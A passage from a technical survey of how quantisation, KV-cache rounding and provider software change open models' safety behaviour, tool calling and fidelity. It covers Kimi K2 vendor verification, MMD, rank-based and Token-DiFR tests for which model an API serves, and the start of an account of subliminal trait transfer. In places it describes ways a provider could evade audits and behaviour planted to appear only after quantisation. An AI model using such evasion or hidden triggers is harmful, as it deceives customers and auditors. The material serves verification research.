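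This explanation is probably incomplete. In the example, the 7% of weights that cross a midpoint each move by 0.1, so the average change over all weights is still 0.007. Rounding replaces many small changes with a few large, scattered ones. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) adds that forgetting can depend on precise combinations of weights, which rounding noise easily disrupts.

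Later experiments fit the idea that small changes are the most fragile. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning had damaged a 6-billion-weight model so heavily that it scored zero on the material to be forgotten, and four-bit rounding restored nothing. *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven unlearning methods. No knowledge returned at eight bits, but a good deal returned at four bits for the methods that had really removed it. The method that removed the most knowledge had the largest relative rebound, with its score on the forgotten material rising 18.9-fold, from only 0.008 to about 0.15.

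Researchers have since tried to make unlearning survive quantisation. For example, *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, to concentrate the unlearning into changes too large for rounding to erase. With one unlearning method on a 7-billion-weight Llama model, this raised the four-bit copy's score from 50.2 to 58.1 on knowledge it was supposed to keep, and forgetting remained strong.

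Other unlearning methods have mostly stayed effective after rounding, without adding weights. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit rounding raised one model's score on questions about forgotten news articles by 9.4 points, to 28.8. A four-bit model that had never trained on the articles scored 35.4, so the increase is no sign that the first model remembered them. *KUDA* (2026) reports that models did not consistently recover hazardous knowledge at four or eight bits, but lost some general ability at four.

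A model may score higher after rounding because forgotten knowledge has returned, or because rounding has made it more willing to answer questions of every kind. To distinguish the two, *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) counts a gain as recovery only if the model's answers to matched control questions don't change by a similar amount.

Erasure also can't explain all of Kaya's results. If rounding mainly undid safety training, four-bit copies should refuse less often than their originals, but the Llama copy refused more. Safety training may change a model's weights more than unlearning does, or refusal may depend on many weights, with some rounding errors making it more likely and others less likely.

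According to earlier research that Kaya cites, someone can also plant behaviour that appears only after quantisation. Users therefore need to test the quantised build as well as the original.

### Quantising with safety in mind

Most quantisation methods try to reproduce the original's outputs as closely as possible on average. Safety training affects only some outputs, so a method can do well on average and still lose it. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed the goal of the optimisation. They start with two versions of the model, one from before its chat and safety training and one from after it. The copy should stay close to the later version and away from the earlier one, so the method minimises

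KL(later‖copy) − 0.75 · KL(earlier‖copy)

The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the later version assigns the highest probability. The second covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two versions, because the training affected these most.

Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to four bits, which is harder than rounding weights alone. They measured safety with SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test:

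| Model | Original | Best competing four-bit method | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovers about half of the loss that remains with the best competing method, but on Qwen2-7B it recovers only a tenth. It takes about four extra minutes of computing for a 7-billion-weight model. The gain also depends on the factor of 0.75, since with 0.5 the Llama-3.1-8B score was 58.1, barely above the competitor's. SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list, so a higher score doesn't show that the copy refuses harmful requests more reliably.

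Another approach is to leave the most important weights unrounded. Al Hakim and colleagues estimate how strongly each weight affects safety and fairness, subtract its effect on general text, and keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits. In the main experiment they left 60% of the weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to four bits with AWQ. The copy averages 11.2 bits per weight, so it needs about 70% of the original's memory, compared with just over a quarter for an ordinary four-bit copy.

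The protected copy was much safer than the original. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 15% of harmful requests in Korean, its plain AWQ copy to 10%, and the protected copy to 66%. In Arabic, the figures were 32%, 25% and 89%. It is unclear why safety rose so much, since the method doesn't train the model and most of the protected copy's weights are the same as the original's. The protected copy may also refuse more harmless requests, as Kaya's Llama copy did. If the aim is a faithful copy, the 51-point rise in Korean is a larger error than the 6-point loss the method was meant to prevent.

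Keeping fewer weights at 16 bits saves more memory but loses some accuracy. With 20% of the weights at 16 bits, the average was 6.4 bits per weight. Harmful answers on another test still fell from 6.1% to 4.8%, but the SafetyBench score dropped from 76.5 to 73.8, below the 75.9 of plain AWQ.

A model can lose refusals even if nobody rounds its weights. As it writes, it stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which many providers round to save memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested the effect of this rounding on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. With a four-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, although its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. Gemma-2-9B kept almost all its refusals at three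 bits but lost 92% of them at two bits. These refusal figures are not net changes, because they leave out requests that the models had previously complied with and now refused.

Xu and colleagues trace much of the damage to a few channels with unusually large values. These widen the step that a layer's channels share, so rounding obscures smaller signals, including those behind refusals in some models. Giving each group of 64 channels its own step restores most refusals in those models. In others, the refusal signals are in the large-value channels themselves, so smaller groups don't help and the most sensitive layers have to stay at 16 bits. A test that takes about 35 minutes on a GPU shows which remedy a model needs. In the best case, the remedy recovered 97% of the lost refusals and slowed the model by less than 1%.

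## Kimi K2 as served by other companies

A company that runs an open model for customers can change the model's behaviour, even without quantising its weights, by formatting the conversation wrongly or misreading the model's output. Both errors occurred with Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025 and has updated several times since.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2-Instruct-0905*, the September 2025 version has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are used to calculate each token. Few people can run such a large model themselves. The smallest set-up for long texts in Moonshot's deployment guide, cited in *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), has 16 data-centre GPUs. Most users therefore send their requests to an endpoint, a network address at which Moonshot or another provider runs the model.

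Many people use Kimi K2 for agents, which depend on tool calls. The user's program sends the model a conversation and a list of tools, with a schema specifying each tool's inputs. A search tool, for example, might need a list of queries. The model either replies in ordinary text or writes a tool call in a special format. The provider's software has to recognise the call, extract the tool's name and inputs, and pass them back to the user's program, which runs the tool. If any of this goes wrong, the agent may stop halfway through its work.

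### Differences between providers

According to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers, and users had no easy way to check this. The company published the K2 Vendor Verifier so that users could compare providers on quality as well as price and speed.

From August 2025, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, checked whether each tool call made in ordinary use was valid JSON (a standard data format), named a tool on the user's list and matched that tool's schema. Clark (2025) reported in *Provider Variance* on 21 October that Kimi K2 called tools more often at some providers than at others. Across all models, tool use varied between providers much more than standard benchmarks suggested. Some of this variation could have arisen because providers had different customers, so OpenRouter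 reduced the weight of large customers and compared the same application at different providers. It held back the full figures to give providers time to look for the causes.

Such differences can shrink within weeks, so a ranking of providers can soon go out of date. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, another open model, on 5 August 2025. Six days later, providers' scores on one benchmark differed widely, but by September most were close together. Clark says that Kimi K2 also improved as providers refined their software. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of open models at commercial providers in late 2025, concludes that a measurement applies only to one provider, model, task and time.

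### Comparing decisions to call a tool

The 2025 verifier sends a provider a fixed set of requests and compares the replies with those Moonshot has already recorded from its official endpoint. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a public set of 2,000 requests, half of the full set. Each request contains a conversation and a list of tools. The main measure is whether the provider's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official endpoint.

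Let TP be the number of requests on which both call a tool, FP the number on which only the copy does, and FN the number on which only the official endpoint does. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24% for a copy of the September version running in vLLM, after several repairs. So

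F1 = 2 · 0.8196 · 0.8524 / (0.8196 + 0.8524) ≈ 0.836

The copy called a tool on 1,325 of about 4,000 requests. The percentages imply that about 1,086 of those calls matched official ones, 239 were extra, and the copy missed 188 that the official endpoint made. The two therefore differed on whether to call a tool in about 427 requests, or 11%, although their total numbers of calls differed by only about 50.

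For a later model, K2 Thinking, Moonshot suggests an F1 of 0.73 as a rough pass mark. If the copy and the official endpoint each called a tool on 1,300 of 4,000 requests, that score would mean they disagreed on about 700. A copy that called a tool on every request would score 0.49. Some of this tolerance is necessary because Moonshot's settings for K2 Thinking draw tokens at random, so even the official endpoint would not repeat all its decisions. The F1 between two official runs would measure how much disagreement this randomness causes.

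The second measure is schema accuracy, the share of the copy's tool calls whose inputs fit the schema. Neither measure shows whether the copy made a sensible choice. The verifier counts an error if the copy searches the web for a fact that the official endpoint stated from memory. The copy passes if both call the search tool, even if the copy searches for something irrelevant.

### Three faults in vLLM

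On 4,000 requests, the official endpoint for the September version made 1,286 tool calls, all well formed. The first attempt to run that version in vLLM produced 248, of which 218 were well formed, or about 17% of the official number. Even if every call had matched an official one, the vLLM copy's F1 would have been only about a third. An engineer traced the problem to three faults.

The first was in how vLLM filled in the chat template. A prompt should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the template adds this marker only if the software sets an option. vLLM set the option, but as a security measure it passed on only options that a model's code explicitly declared. Kimi's code accepted this one without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead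 of replying.

The engineer found this fault by applying the template outside vLLM and sending the finished prompt to a lower-level endpoint that does no formatting. Most of the failures disappeared. Moonshot then declared the option in the model's files, and the engineer proposed a change to vLLM to prevent the same problem with other models.

The second fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. When an assistant's message only calls a tool, its text field is empty. vLLM converted the empty field into a list containing one empty piece of text. Kimi's template could handle only plain text, so it printed the list, with its brackets and field names, into the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to handle both forms.

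The third fault was in the parser, the code that reads tool calls in the model's output. Kimi's format gives each call an identifier such as "functions.search:2", and vLLM found the tool's name by splitting this at the full stop. But the model sometimes wrote only "search:2", typically when earlier calls in the conversation came from another system and used a different style. Without the full stop, the parser failed and discarded the call. This rarely matters on Moonshot's service, because the software renames old identifiers before the model reads them. Moonshot advises other providers to do the same, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser.

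After Moonshot updated its files, the engineer ran the test again:

| | Tool calls | Well formed | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official endpoint | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| Official "Turbo" endpoint | 1,301 | 1,301 | 0 |
| vLLM before the repairs | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM after the repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

(The text of the same account gives slightly different final figures, 971 well-formed calls and 316 malformed ones.)

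The number of well-formed calls rose from 17% to 78% of the official number, but schema accuracy fell from 88% to 76% because malformed calls increased faster than well-formed ones, from 30 to 318. A provider that published only schema accuracy could make the broken version look better than the repaired one.

Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not on the current list, such as an image generator that the conversation had mentioned earlier. The vLLM project calls this a known weakness of the model itself. Moonshot's service prevents it with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would lead to the name of an unlisted tool. vLLM had no equivalent for Kimi at the time.

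None of the repairs changed the weights. The first two faults came from mismatches between vLLM and the chat template, and the third came from the parser. The calls to unlisted tools do come from the weights, but the original has the same weights. Its perfect schema accuracy depends on software that Moonshot did not include with the weights.

### Similar problems at other providers

Groq, another provider, also lacked constrained decoding for Kimi K2. In a thread on its support forum, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, staff said they were developing it. Meanwhile, they had changed the parser to return an error when it detects a failed tool call, so that the user's program can retry.

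Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* describes faults the company encountered when it began serving a later version, Kimi K2.5. The model occasionally produced the token that ends a reply while it was still reasoning, so it never reached the tool call. Fireworks now blocks that token during the reasoning phase, and says that Moonshot's service has a similar safeguard. In other conversations, the user's program sent an empty reasoning field, which the template printed as the word "none". The word was repeated through the conversation, and the model sometimes began to write about it.

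On launch day, Fireworks' overloaded servers returned empty replies with a code that means success, so users' programs didn't retry. The failure could easily be mistaken for a problem with the model.

### The six checks of the 2026 verifier

After the release of K2 Thinking in November 2025, users often reported unexpected benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of these reports to wrong sampling settings. But on one benchmark, scores from other companies' endpoints also differed starkly from the official ones, and Moonshot then found such differences at many providers. With K2.6, in 2026, it released the broader Kimi Vendor Verifier:

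| Check | What the model or endpoint has to do | Faults it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Reject forbidden sampling settings | Wrong settings |
| OCRBench | Read text in images | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems at length | Faults in the KV cache, damage from quantisation |
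| K2VV ToolCall | Call tools when the official endpoint does, in valid form | Template and parser faults, which add up in agents |
| SWE-Bench | Fix real software as an agent | Faults that appear only over many steps |

The pre-verification check covers five settings, including temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, and top-p, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens. In thinking mode, Moonshot's endpoint accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the check sends tiny requests that ask the model to say "OK", some with the official value of a setting and some with a wrong one. The endpoint must accept the official values and reject the wrong ones. Server failures don't count as rejections, so an unreliable provider can't pass by accident.

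A provider can fail this check because of a deliberate choice. Fireworks uses Moonshot's recommended values by default but lets customers change them, because customers expect to be able to. By its own account, Fireworks matches the official results on the verifier's benchmarks.

AIME2025 can reveal errors that build up over a long answer, because the model may write up to 98,304 tokens per answer. Moonshot averages 32 attempts at each problem to reduce noise. The official endpoint scores 98.4% on AIME2025, 91.0% on OCRBench and 78.8% on MMMU Pro. Low precision alone doesn't make a copy unfaithful. Willison (2025) notes in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that Moonshot released that model with four-bit weights, so a provider that serves it at four bits is serving the original.

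The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Outsiders can run only five of the six checks because Moonshot hasn't published its SWE-Bench check, which depends on a protected environment for running code. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models and plans a public leaderboard.

According to Fireworks AI, the verifier tests tool calls only with reasoning switched off, so it would not catch the unstable output Fireworks found when K2.5 combined reasoning with tool calls. Fireworks suspects that the model itself causes the instability.

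### Limits of the method

Wu and colleagues point out that text alone cannot prove which part of a service has changed or whether the change was deliberate. A customer who saw the first vLLM result might have suspected severe quantisation or a different model, but the main cause was a missing marker. The engineer found it by bypassing vLLM's formatting, which a customer can't do if the provider offers only a chat endpoint. The six checks narrow the possibilities. For example, a copy that fails only on images probably has a fault in how it handles images. But a poor AIME2025 score could come from either the KV cache or quantisation.

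Another difficulty with using the developer's endpoint as the standard is that it renames identifiers and uses constrained decoding, so a provider could run the published files unchanged and still score badly. The endpoint can also have faults. In *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API*, a developer of the programming agent Kilo Code reports that Moonshot's K2 Thinking endpoint rejected tool schemas containing true-or-false inputs, which the specification allows. A provider that accepted them would follow the specification more closely than the official endpoint.

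A more serious doubt arose in September 2026, when Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly answering some Kimi users' requests with Claude. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* puts the number at nearly 300,000 requests in one instance. Moonshot declined to comment. Anthropic is a competitor, and there is no evidence that the verifier's recorded answers came from Claude. But if the accusation is true, replies from the official endpoint did not always come from Kimi's weights.

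The standard may not stay available either. Moonshot plans to retire its K2.6 endpoint at the end of December 2026, according to TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models*. The recorded answers could still be used after that, but nobody could collect new ones.

A dishonest provider could also cheat, because the tool-call requests are public. It could send any request on the public list to a faithful copy and everything else to a cheaper model. Wu and colleagues note that secret questions only delay this, since they can leak or become recognisable through repeated use. Clark doesn't believe that any of OpenRouter's providers has lowered quality on purpose, though OpenRouter's business depends on those companies. OpenRouter's checks on customers' tool calls are harder to cheat than a public test, because the provider would have to serve ordinary requests well. The checks can show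 that a call is malformed, but not whether the original model would have made the same call.

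## Testing from outside which model an API serves

Providers sell access to a model through an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends and receives text. Moonshot AI's verifier compares such a service with the developer's own endpoint. If a model's weights are public, anyone can compare the service with a trusted copy instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this in *Model Equality Testing* for 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Text from 11 of the endpoints had a different distribution from the text that Meta's released weights produce.

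All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The endpoints at Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. Together had announced that it used quantisation, so an endpoint may pass without serving the exact weights. The answers date from the summer of 2024 and don't show what these companies serve now.

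### Comparing two samples of text

Gao and colleagues compare an endpoint with the original model using a two-sample test, which estimates whether two collections of answers could have come from the same distribution. They compare collections rather than single answers because the endpoint and the original both usually draw tokens at random.

The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are, known as a kernel. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. From this count they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

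MMD = (average similarity within the original's answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 · (average similarity between the two)

If the endpoint runs the original model, its answers are on average as similar to the original's answers as the original's answers are to each other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero.

Suppose the prompt is "The sea was", and each side answers four times:

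- Original: deep blue, deep blue, deep blue, deep grey
- Endpoint: pale blue, pale blue, pale grey, pale grey

The original's answers form six pairs. Three pairs match in both words and three in one, for an average of 9/6 = 1.5. The endpoint's pairs average 8/6, or about 1.33. There are 16 pairs with one answer from each side. They never match in the first word, and eight of them match in the second, for an average of 0.5. So

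MMD ≈ 1.5 + 1.33 − 2 · 0.5 = 1.83

To find out whether chance could explain this value, the tester pools the eight answers and divides them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 divisions, only the original one and the same one with the groups swapped give an MMD of 1.83 or more. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, which would be fairly good evidence that the models differ. Larger samples can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so a program tries a random selection.

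In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a short piece of a Wikipedia article in one of five languages, and answers of up to 50 tokens. They tried the test on copies they had quantised or watermarked themselves. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (the probability that it flags a copy that differs from the original) was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In the audit, an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 16-bit and 32-bit versions, so no company failed for serving ordinary 16-bit weights. The most expensive audit of one endpoint on one set of prompts cost $0.93.

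The test also measures how large a difference is. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model. In one set of examples, Perplexity's three continuations of a passage about a book all named the same publisher and year, while those from the original varied. Less random sampling could produce this repetition even with the original weights.

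A provider can also hide a cheaper copy by using it for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from 70-billion-weight Llama models with answers from their 8-bit copies. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the MMD test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. For three smaller models, the test detected the 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time, even when the copy supplied every answer.

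### A test that looks like ordinary use

The MMD test sends each prompt several times, so a provider could watch for repeated prompts and route them to a faithful copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026) introduces a test without this weakness. The tester takes prompts from real conversations and sends each one to the endpoint only once. A trusted copy on the tester's own computer answers each prompt 100 times.

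The trusted copy then scores all the answers. At each position in an answer, it ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least probable. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer containing only top-ranked tokens scores zero, and less likely tokens raise the score.

For each prompt, the tester calculates what share of the 100 local answers score lower than the endpoint's answer. If both sides run the same model, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so over many prompts these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the endpoint picks unlikely tokens more often than the original does, the shares bunch towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

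ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ )²

where n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest share. With four prompts, perfectly even shares would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a value of about 0.02, which is no cause for suspicion. Shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, and an honest endpoint would produce a value that high less than 5% of the time.

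Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that used a quantised copy for anything from none to all of their requests, and averaged each test's power over that whole range:

| Quantised copy | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
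| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |

Both tests should flag about 5% of honest endpoints by chance, so they hardly detect most 8-bit copies.

The MMD test can flag an endpoint because of a trivial difference. In a trial on commercial endpoints, it flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. With the space restored, the MMD test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials. The rank-based test flagged it in 19% even without the space. Both tests flagged the Llama endpoints at two other providers, Nebius and Novita, as different from the original.

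Requests in the rank-based test are hard to tell from normal traffic, but a provider might still evade it. Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a provider who knows the method and could send the most revealing prompts to the real model.

Testing is also difficult because honest providers serve the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures, add penalties for repeated words or insert a default system prompt, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, raised the alarm thresholds of both tests until a range of such settings could pass. With those thresholds, neither test had any power in the main comparison to detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model.

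TokenRhythm's method measures how unlikely the claimed model would be to give each answer. It fits one temperature to the whole batch, which corrects for most differences in settings, then counts the answers that are still unusually unlikely. The method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types. It flagged each of 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the claimed model in at most 7% of trials. But in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the substitution. The company adapted the rival tests itself, so its comparison needs independent confirmation.

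Whether a change of settings should count as a difference depends on what the customer wants to know. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) excludes such changes, on the grounds that they bring no extra profit to a provider that charges by the token. That seems reasonable for a customer looking for fraud, but a customer who needs the same behaviour as the original would want to know about them. The faults in Kimi K2's early vLLM version, for example, lay entirely outside the weights.

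### Replaying a request with the same random seed

The tests so far treat the randomness in an endpoint's answers as noise. If the provider reveals the random numbers it used, a tester can check almost every token individually. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, November 2025) describes such a method, called Token-DiFR.

Many inference programs draw a token by adding a random number to every token's score and picking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The verifier asks the provider to use a particular seed, then runs a trusted copy over the prompt and the returned answer. At each position, the verifier adds the same random numbers to the trusted copy's scores and sees which token wins. The Token-DiFR score is the gap between the winner and the token that the provider returned:

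δ = (s_v + T · g_v) − (s_c + T · g_c)

Here s is the trusted copy's score for a token, g is the random number and T is the temperature. The letter v marks the verifier's winning token, and c marks the provider's token. If the two are the same, δ is zero.

For example, the trusted copy might give "blue" a score of 2.0 and "grey" 1.5. At a temperature of 1, with random numbers of −0.2 and 0.2, the totals are 1.8 and 1.7, so "blue" wins. Rounding to four bits might change the scores to 1.9 and 1.6. The totals are then 1.7 and 1.8, so the provider returns "grey". The verifier records a δ of 0.1 for this token. A completely different model would more often return tokens that the trusted copy scores far lower, producing a much larger δ.

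The verifier always continues from the text the provider returned, so one changed token doesn't spoil the comparison of later ones. This works much better than comparing whole answers. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with greedy decoding, no answer exactly matched their local copy's. Checking a text is also faster than generating it, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

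When the provider was honest, over 98% of tokens matched. The mismatches came from numerical noise caused by different chips and batch sizes. A slightly altered model often matches on more than 95% of tokens too, so the verifier has to average δ over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues report that Token-DiFR detected four-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. The AUC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is 1 if every batch of tokens from the four-bit copy scores higher than every batch from the original, and 0.5 if the score is no better than guessing. Detecting a copy in which only the KV cache was rounded to eight bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

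These results, including which faults the test can find, depend on which setups count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, detecting four-bit quantisation took a few thousand tokens when the honest group included several types of chip. With that group, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Running the correct model in Hugging Face's software caused differences about as large as those from the eight-bit cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group in their main analysis.

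Token-DiFR requires more cooperation from the provider than the text-based tests do. The provider has to accept a seed with each request and use a sampling method that the verifier can reproduce. vLLM already accepts seeds, but some providers may use their own software. The verifier also needs the weights, so outsiders can't use the method on closed models such as Claude, although their developers could use it to check their own servers. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by using a smaller one to draft its text.

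If a provider won't accept seeds, a verifier can still send requests at temperature zero, where the random numbers have no effect. This would catch an honest mistake, but a dishonest provider could serve the real model only at temperature zero. A verifier can also measure how improbable the answers are on average under the trusted copy. Detecting faults such as quantisation this way takes five to ten times as much text. Karvonen and colleagues also easily defeated this test by adjusting the temperature of a four-bit copy until the average matched, although Token-DiFR still detected that copy.

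A variant, Activation-DiFR, detects four-bit quantisation equally well from only two tokens. The provider sends compressed fingerprints of the model's intermediate results, and the verifier compares them with its own. A match shows that the provider ran the right model over the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could generate the text with a cheaper model and compute the fingerprints afterwards, but it would still have to run the expensive model and would lose most of the savings.

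### Log-probabilities and secure hardware

Some providers return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities behind each token. These reveal far more than text does. Secure hardware can go further and certify what a server is running. The table compares both with the three tests above:

| Method | What it assumes | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Samples from a trusted copy | Less than $1 per audit in 2024 | The endpoint's text has a different distribution |
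| Rank-based test | A trusted copy on the tester's machine | 100 local answers per prompt | The same, with prompts that look ordinary |
| Token-DiFR | A trusted copy, a shared seed and a known sampling method | One local pass over each answer | The tokens don't follow from the claimed model and settings |
| Log-probabilities | A provider that returns genuine ones | About $0.14 a year for hourly checks | The model or the system running it has changed |
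| Attestation | Secure chips, a willing provider and an honest chip maker | About 3% of a busy server's output | Which software and weights the server loaded |

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduced the cheap log-probability check. The check sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the check averages them over ten requests from each of two dates and compares the averages with a permutation test. On 290 altered versions of five small models, the check had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. The log-probability check could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks with the MMD test would cost $146 a year at the same prices.

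Chauvin and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 endpoints for more than four months. At six of the providers, endpoints seemed to change between 0.8 and 2.2 times a year on average. Such a change could be a new model, a different system prompt or just new inference software. Without a trusted copy to compare with, the check can't show whether an endpoint had the right model to begin with. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. As Cai and colleagues note, a provider can stop returning them, or return genuine ones only for requests that look like tests.

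Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust option. It provides a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip where even the server's owner cannot alter the programs and data. The chip can issue an attestation, a signed record of the software and weights it loaded, which the user compares with hashes of the published versions. Unlike a file signature, which shows only that a stored file is genuine, an attestation can show that the server is running it.

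On one NVIDIA H100, secure mode reduced the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 15% for a single request and by 3% for 64 simultaneous requests. Adoption is the larger obstacle because the provider has to install suitable hardware and publish enough of its software for users to know which hashes to expect. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

A mathematical proof that the provider did the calculation correctly would remove even that need for trust. But generating one took about 44 minutes per token for a Llama model with 7 billion weights, according to research that Karvonen and colleagues cite.

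### One name, different systems

Two customers who request the same model by name can get systems that behave differently, even if the provider serves the right weights. In June 2026, an experimenter sent 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview by two routes, Google's own API and OpenRouter. Each request went out by both routes at the same time, with identical prompts and visible settings. A system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible. Eleven language models graded the answers. By their median verdict, the model complied with 57% of the requests sent through OpenRouter and 12% of those sent through Google.

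Three days later, the experimenter repeated the test, and the gap between the routes remained. By a simpler automatic count, the model complied with 57 of the 100 requests through OpenRouter both times, but 36 individual decisions changed, 18 in each direction. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of how this system treats a request.

OpenRouter also let the experimenter choose between two Google services for the same model. Both reported the same dated version, but the model complied with 27% of the requests through one and 2% through the other. The automatic count may have missed some compliant answers from the second service, so the exact gap is uncertain. When the experimenter sent the requests twice by the same route, both compliance rates were about 19%, so the method itself doesn't create a gap.

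Compliance also changed over time. Through OpenRouter, the same dated version complied with 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19% of the requests in five runs over twelve days.

The cause could be different weights, a hidden system prompt or some other setting. The experimenter couldn't see what OpenRouter passed on to Google, and had to rely on OpenRouter's report of which service answered. The study covers one model, one intermediary and 100 requests, so it shows a large gap is possible but not how common such gaps are.

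A safety result that names only the model can therefore mislead. An evaluator who tested this model through Google could have reported that it refuses 88% of such requests, while a customer using OpenRouter on the same day would have had fewer than half refused. The result applies to the whole system the evaluator tested, including its hidden instructions, filters and settings, and only while these stay the same.

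The tests in this section would help only partly with Gemini. Its weights are not public, so outsiders have no trusted copy and can only compare one route to the model with another. An attestation that covered only the weights could be identical for both routes if the difference lay in a system prompt. A useful attestation would also have to cover the instructions and filters around the model, and customers would need one with each answer. Without such attestations, evaluators can report the route, date and settings along with the model's name, send each request several times, and repeat the test on the endpoint that customers will use.

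## Traits that pass from teacher to student through number sequences

Testers can check an API from outside because a model's text carries traces of the weights that produced it. These traces also matter in distillation, where a student trained on a teacher's text can take on a preference of the teacher's that the text never mentions. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in a 2025 preprint and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

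### Owls in lists of numbers

In the best-known experiment, the traces are in lists of numbers. The steps below follow van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, who reran it with the original code:

- A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
- The teacher sees the start of a list and adds up to ten whole numbers between 0 and 999. It does this 30,000 times.
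- A program discards every reply that isn't a plain list in the requested format, and the experimenters keep 10,000 of the rest.
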